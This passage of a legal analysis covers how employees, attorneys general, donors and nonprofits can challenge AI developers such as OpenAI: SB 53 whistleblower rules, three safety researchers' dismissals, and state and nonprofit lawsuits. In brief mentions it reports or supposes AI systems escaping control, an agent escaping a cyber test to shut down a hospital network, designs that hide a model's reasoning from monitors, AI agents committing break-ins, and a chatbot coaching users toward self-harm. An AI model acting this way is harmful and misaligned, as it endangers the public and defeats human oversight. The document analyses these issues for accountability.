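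California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law's safety rules or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report, but not proof. According to the text on FindLaw, the report can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

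SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this could include everyone in information security or only the few people who study catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, including breaches of SB 53. Neither law protects contractors, though AI companies often hire them to test models. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

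The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow too. Besides meeting the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. At a large developer, the two laws together work out roughly like this:

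| What the employee has learned | Who can safely report it in California |
|---|---|
| The company hid a critical safety incident from the state | Any employee |
| The company skipped a test that its published framework promises | Any employee |
| A model that breaks no rule could help terrorists kill thousands with a virus | Covered employees only |
| A model that breaks no rule could cause 40 deaths | Probably nobody |
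| A model that breaks no rule could help human hackers do $5 billion of damage | Probably nobody, because people would direct the attack |

An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law could risk their career and achieve little, even if the report is protected. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

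The reporting rules also give companies another reason to write vague frameworks, since any employee can report a specific promise that the company breaks.

### The channel to the board

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

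OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The legal duty to share reports with directors is new, and it makes it harder for directors to say they weren't informed.

The channel can be slow, though. A company that shares its reports with directors on April 1 and next on September 30 has done so once in each quarter, but a warning filed on April 2 would take nearly six months to reach them. At OpenAI, the directors who must receive the reports are probably those of OpenAI Group. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, isn't one of them, but he should still see the reports because the committee's chair receives the same regular information as the directors.

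An employee who sues for retaliation must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's suit is a greater risk to a company with billions in revenue.

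Under SB 53, employees can use the anonymous channel on a good-faith hunch, but a retaliation claim requires reasonable cause. An employee who reports a hunch anonymously may have no claim under the law if the company identifies and fires them.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law protects more people and more kinds of warning than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it covers contractors and warnings about dangers that break no law, and it can apply when only one person faces significant harm. Since 2025, Illinois's general law has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. In either state, a tester could probably report a model that might cause 40 deaths.

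From 2027, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add to the violations that staff in those states can report. A researcher employed in San Francisco normally can't rely on either state's protections.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would apply nationwide. It would protect people who take warnings about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. They would complain to the Labor Department first and could sue in federal court if the department didn't act, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies couldn't make staff sign these rights away. The bill would also protect warnings about substantial dangers that break no law. By June 2026 it had not passed its first Senate committee,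 according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

### Confidentiality terms and employees' stock

AI companies have good reasons for secrecy, since rivals want their designs and a detailed account of how a model helps with bioweapons could be dangerous. But secrecy can also stop staff from warning outsiders. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Later that year, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had removed its non-disparagement clauses and the terms that let it cancel equity employees had already earned, according to CapEdge.

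In California, a contract can't lawfully stop an employee from making the reports that state law protects, but it can still forbid the employee to tell a journalist, a rival lab or an outside safety group. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover an employee who discloses secrets to warn of a danger that breaks no law.

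Employees who owned stock when the company released a model can bring the same suits as other shareholders, and they may already know what an outside shareholder would need months of litigation to learn. For example, the tester who wrote the 90-page report doesn't need section 220 to find out that it exists. Using the report in a suit is riskier. The trade-secret immunity covers complaints filed under seal, but the company could still argue that the employee took documents for some other purpose.

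### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, one of the two research groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped to popularise "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up. The three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that might hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it.

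On September 1 the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI set out to find the leaker. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, the other group in the investigation. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

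Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job, and that it put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI objected that he talked too much to outside safety groups, although it had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni called the firings "pretextual", and Korbak believes that his warnings about monitoring cost him his job.

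OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had discussed publicly, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It said that Signal was an unapproved channel but not the sole reason for the firings, and that it had no problem with Wang's access in itself. It has not published details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

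The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI dismissed three prominent internal critics at once, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation, which makes it easier to suspect a pretext. But a company is entitled to investigate a leak of its designs. Korbak considers disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and he may be right, but they also destroy evidence that could clear the people who use them. OpenAI's later conduct helps its case a little, because the three feared it would use their dismissal to push out independent auditors, but in November it announced that four outside groups would assess its safety work.

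None of the three seems to have sued. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would probably be a weak basis for a claim under SB 53, because the law doesn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Their internal warnings would be a stronger basis. Balesni, for example, had discussed the monitoring proposal with a senior executive and a board member. The researchers would have to persuade a judge that they had reported a specific danger and not just taken a side in a research debate. If they did, and showed that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its account with evidence it has so far kept private.

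On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman to ask what three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026). They asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13 and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. Their letter has no legal force. California's attorney general has more power to get answers, and his office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward when he sued OpenAI on November 16, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

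### Letters, resignations and a court brief

Employees have had their largest effect on an AI company's board without using any legal right. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back. The letter worked because the company couldn't operate without them. Several of the employees most worried about safety, including Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed it. Collective pressure from staff promotes whatever most of them want, which in this case was Altman's return.

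Since then, employees have used letters to ask for more caution. In June 2024 current and former staff of several AI companies called for a "right to warn" the public, arguing that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives (quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). In July 2026 more than a thousand people at the leading companies signed a letter in favour of pacing. That September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed the idea. The letter may have influenced them, but the Hugging Face attack probably had more effect.

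Former employees can also tell a court what they saw. In April 2025, twelve of them asked the judge in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI to consider a brief arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of the business. The brief gave them no right to a ruling, but they could describe first-hand how OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit them. Former staff also joined an open letter that month urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. OpenAI soon agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general had the power to stop the plan, so their objections must have counted for much more than the brief.

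Raising concerns internally can also work. Days before the three dismissals, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report.

### What a board must do with a warning

Directors don't have to agree with an employee who warns them, but they have to respond in good faith. A board that questions the safety team, asks someone independent to check the claim, and records why it went ahead has probably done enough, even if the employee turns out to be right. Directors who approve a dismissal because of a protected report face much greater legal risk, since they are knowingly causing the company to break the law.

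An ignored warning can later serve as a red flag in an oversight claim. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a cyber test and shuts down a hospital network. An employee's earlier warning would help a shareholder to different degrees:

- "We are moving too fast" would be too general, much like the business risks in Boeing's board reports.
- "Our cyber tests run without monitoring" would be strong evidence if the directors read it and did nothing.
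- The same message sent only to the head of security would help a claim against that officer, but not one against directors who never saw it.

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. According to DT Next, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. Nobody has reported that the board saw the emails, so they are better evidence against officers than against directors.

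A shareholder could still cite the press report when requesting the board's minutes. An employee who wants a warning to count later should therefore put it in writing, make it specific, and send it through a channel that reaches the directors.

In their letter of October 8, the three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They addressed the letter to the company's board members and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. If OpenAI later adopted a design that hid the reasoning, and a model caused a disaster that monitoring would have caught, a shareholder's lawyers would quote the letter, and the directors would need minutes showing what they had done about it.

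## Attorneys general, donors and public-interest groups

People who own no stock in an AI company can still sue it or persuade a state official to do so. The business judgment rule doesn't apply to most of their claims, because those claims don't depend on duties that directors owe the company. A state that sues over deceptive advertising is enforcing a duty the company owes its customers, so it doesn't matter whether a careful and disinterested board approved the advertisements. For the same reason, exculpation clauses don't help the company either.

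Outsiders have to point to a law the company broke or a promise it made. Few laws forbid building a dangerous model, so most outsiders who sue rely on older laws about charities, advertising and public nuisances.

### Attorneys general and charitable assets

Nobody owns a charity, and its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, are usually too numerous to bring a lawsuit themselves. State law therefore makes the attorney general responsible for ensuring that a charity uses its assets for its stated purpose. California's attorney general can demand a charity's records, sue to recover misused assets and ask a judge to remove directors.

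Everyone else can usually only ask the attorney general to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025) describes a petition from more than 50 organisations, led by LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, asking Rob Bonta to investigate OpenAI. Bonta did not have to act on it. A private person in California can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue over a charity, but the attorney general can refuse.

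Charity law is the main exception to the point about the business judgment rule. California gives a nonprofit's directors much the same protection if they act in good faith and make reasonable inquiries. Bonta would have to overcome that protection if he accused the OpenAI Foundation's directors of approving a release carelessly.

The 2025 agreements make an attorney general's job easier because they replaced broad duties with specific promises, such as keeping the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit. They also provide for notice of important changes, meetings with OpenAI and the use of outside experts. If OpenAI decided to move the committee to the for-profit company, the state should hear about it in advance, could object at a meeting, and could sue to reverse the move if OpenAI went ahead. The state would have to prove only that the committee had moved, not that any model was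 dangerous.

A reckless release would be much harder to challenge, because the agreements give the states no vote on releases. Bonta would have to show that the people who approved it had considered money when they were allowed to consider only the mission. His best tool would be his power to investigate, because he can demand committee minutes that a shareholder of OpenAI Group probably can't get.

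The states could also threaten to reopen the restructuring they agreed not to oppose. The threat weakens as OpenAI sells more stock to investors who relied on the deal, and a judge would almost certainly prefer a narrower remedy.

In his suit over the Hugging Face attack, Bonta asks for abatement (an order to clean up a nuisance), an injunction and civil penalties. These are typical remedies in nuisance and consumer law, so a developer that had never been a charity could face a similar suit.

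### Musk v. Altman

Donors normally can't sue over how a charity spends their gifts, because the money is no longer theirs. The usual exception is for donors who kept some right over the gift, for example in a written agreement. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, gave it $38 million through an intermediary, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, alleging that they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping.

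Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Because he had given through an intermediary, the defendants could argue that he had no right to enforce the terms of the gift, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial. So a donor without a formal gift agreement can sometimes get a case to trial, at least in one federal trial court.

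On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, so his claims failed if the harm occurred before August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. Musk testified that he understood how much OpenAI had changed only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that someone so close to the company should have known much earlier. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the claims.

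Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI appealed to the same court during the summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

The verdict left open whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose, but it shows how hard it is for donors to challenge a charity that changes gradually. Each step may look too small to justify a lawsuit, and by the time the direction is obvious, the deadline to sue over the early steps has passed.

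Even a donor who sued in time would have little say over whether a model is approved. Suppose a foundation gives the OpenAI Foundation $50 million under a contract that reserves the money for staff to advise the safety committee. If the OpenAI Foundation spends it on grants to museums, the donor can sue. If the committee hires the staff, ignores their advice and approves a dangerous model, the donor probably has no claim, because the money was spent as the contract required.

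### Florida's case

Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that Florida, another plaintiff, relies on evidence from the trial, including Brockman's diary and testimony from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, alleging ten violations of state law. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and creating a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the health or safety of the community. Attorney General James Uthmeier's office began looking at the company after learning that the man accused of a 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University had used ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible.

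Florida alleges, among other things, that OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week to beat a launch by Google. If a shareholder sued over that timetable, the directors would reply that it was a business judgment. Florida can cite the same timetable to argue that OpenAI knew less about the model's safety than it led customers to believe, and the business judgment rule is not a defense to that claim.

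Deciding which court would hear the case took the first months. OpenAI moved it to federal court on July 2 because one claim depends on a federal children's privacy law, and a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), it would bar OpenAI from:

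- developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval from a third party
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- collecting data from children under 13 without written notice
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability or human qualities
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep people using it

Someone who wants a temporary injunction normally has to prove that waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm. Florida argues that a state enforcing its own consumer law doesn't have to prove this, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). If the judge agrees, the main question will be whether OpenAI broke that law.

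Uthmeier also quoted Altman's calls for the industry to slow down, and wrote that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The argument is weak because, as OpenAI replied, supporting rules for every developer doesn't mean accepting an order against one. OpenAI also said it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Florida's order would leave that judgment to someone outside the company. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

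### Eight more states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in its own state court, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, and that the chatbot coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. They also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). None of the courts appears to have ruled by early December.

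The states also want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This demand doesn't fit the rest of the case very well, because an injunction should stop the wrong that the plaintiff has proved. If OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe for ten-year-olds when it wasn't, a judge can order it to stop the marketing or keep ten-year-olds out. But OpenAI hasn't deceived any parents by developing an experimental model that only its researchers use.

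The nuisance claim is a better basis for that order because it concerns danger rather than deception. The states would still have to show that the research threatens their own residents and that a judge in Iowa or Kansas should control work done mostly in California. Florida faces the same difficulty in demanding that OpenAI develop no models without outside approval.

### Four nonprofits against five developers

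The broadest request came on November 12, when the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the suit. They also asked it to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

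The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. The ban on unlawful practices lets a plaintiff "borrow" a violation of another law, often one the plaintiff could not sue under directly. The practices the nonprofits call unlawful include using AI to improve AI and trying to build superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the nonprofits also argue the companies violate California's policies on developing AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from intruders.

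The plaintiffs also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. The law should help their claims over break-ins that AI agents have already committed, but the plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies include such warnings partly so that shareholders can't accuse them of hiding risks, but other plaintiffs can use them too.

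None of the four groups claims to be an injured customer. Before 2004 that wouldn't have mattered, because anyone could sue under this law on the public's behalf. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

A group can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to respond to the conduct it is challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), an association of doctors objected to an insurer's policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, partly by advising doctors. The California Supreme Court held that this could be enough if the spending served the group's genuine, existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

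The nonprofits therefore say they diverted resources from planned work to address the threats from each company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. If a children's charity spends 300 hours helping schools respond to a chatbot that gives pupils dangerous advice, those hours should support a claim against the chatbot's developer, though probably not against the other four companies. But the companies will argue that an organisation founded to campaign against dangerous AI was only doing its normal work.

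Federal courts are stricter about standing. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, that a group can't gain standing just by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. That ruling doesn't bind California courts when they apply state law. Moving the suit to federal court might not help the companies much, because a federal judge who found no standing would generally have to send it back to state court.

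No defendant had filed a response by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

### The routes compared

OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence. Those plaintiffs have the clearest standing to sue, but damages for past injuries don't directly stop the next release.

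| Who can sue | On what ground | Main obstacle | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general supervising a charity | Misused assets or, at OpenAI, a broken 2025 commitment | No vote on releases, and no power over companies without a charity | An order to keep the commitment, return assets or remove directors |
| Attorney general protecting the public | Deceptive marketing, public nuisance or breach of a state AI safety law | Tying a limit on research to the violation proved | Penalties and changes to the product |
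| Donor or co-founder | Broken terms of a gift to a charity | Standing and time limits | An order enforcing the terms or returning money to the charity |
| Nonprofit in California | Unlawful or unfair business practice | Showing that it lost money or property, and that the practice is unlawful or unfair | Injunction, but no damages |
| Injured person | Negligence or a defective product | Proving that the model caused the injury | Damages |

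### Can a judge supervise model development?

The strongest objection to the broader requests is that judges don't know how to run an AI laboratory and have no mandate to set national AI policy. OpenAI has already argued the second point. In 2025 a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could show that the product was safe. OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

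California courts can similarly decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy. A state appeals court did so in 2001, in a hospital district's dispute over how a health insurer paid for care. But in 2010 another appeals court ruled that a court could hear a patient's claim that the insurer Kaiser had illegally denied autism treatment, because courts routinely decide whether a company broke a specific statute.

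The nonprofits can reply that courts often enjoin unlawful practices, including ones judges couldn't carry out themselves. A judge can order a chemical plant to stop poisoning a river without knowing how to run the plant. Judges can also appoint experts or monitors. In August 2026 New Mexico won a $567 million nuisance-abatement order against Meta, on top of $375 million in penalties, so complicated technology doesn't prevent a state court from ruling against a company.

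The reply works well for some of the orders plaintiffs want and badly for others. A judge could easily enforce a ban on advertising ChatGPT as safe for young children. Florida's demand for outside approval would be harder to enforce, but a third party would make the technical judgment, if the two sides could agree on one. The states' "aligned with human values" condition has no accepted test, so OpenAI couldn't know in advance whether it was complying.

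The nonprofits' freeze would be hard to enforce, even with a fixed date, because capability isn't a single number. If a new Claude model were better at chemistry but worse at hacking than the old one, the judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable" overall, and might face the same question after every update. Banning all training of new frontier models would be easier to enforce, but would also stop companies from building safer ones.

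A larger problem is that courts enjoin unlawful practices, and it is far from clear that training a more capable model is unlawful. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety failures substantial but doubts that it entitles a court to suspend a whole field of development. California's SB 53 regulates frontier developers without requiring them to stop development, and the companies will argue that the legislature chose that approach. The nonprofits can answer that, under a 1999 decision of the California Supreme Court, a practice is exempt from the unfair-competition law only if another law actually permits it, and SB 53 does not give companies permission to train any model they like.

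That answer may keep the suit alive for a while, but a freeze on five companies still seems very unlikely. Orders about marketing, children and unmonitored tests have a much better chance, and even a narrow order could affect directors. If a judge ordered OpenAI not to run cyber tests without monitoring, and its directors knowingly let unmonitored tests continue, they would be acting in bad faith, and shareholders could sue them over the company's losses.
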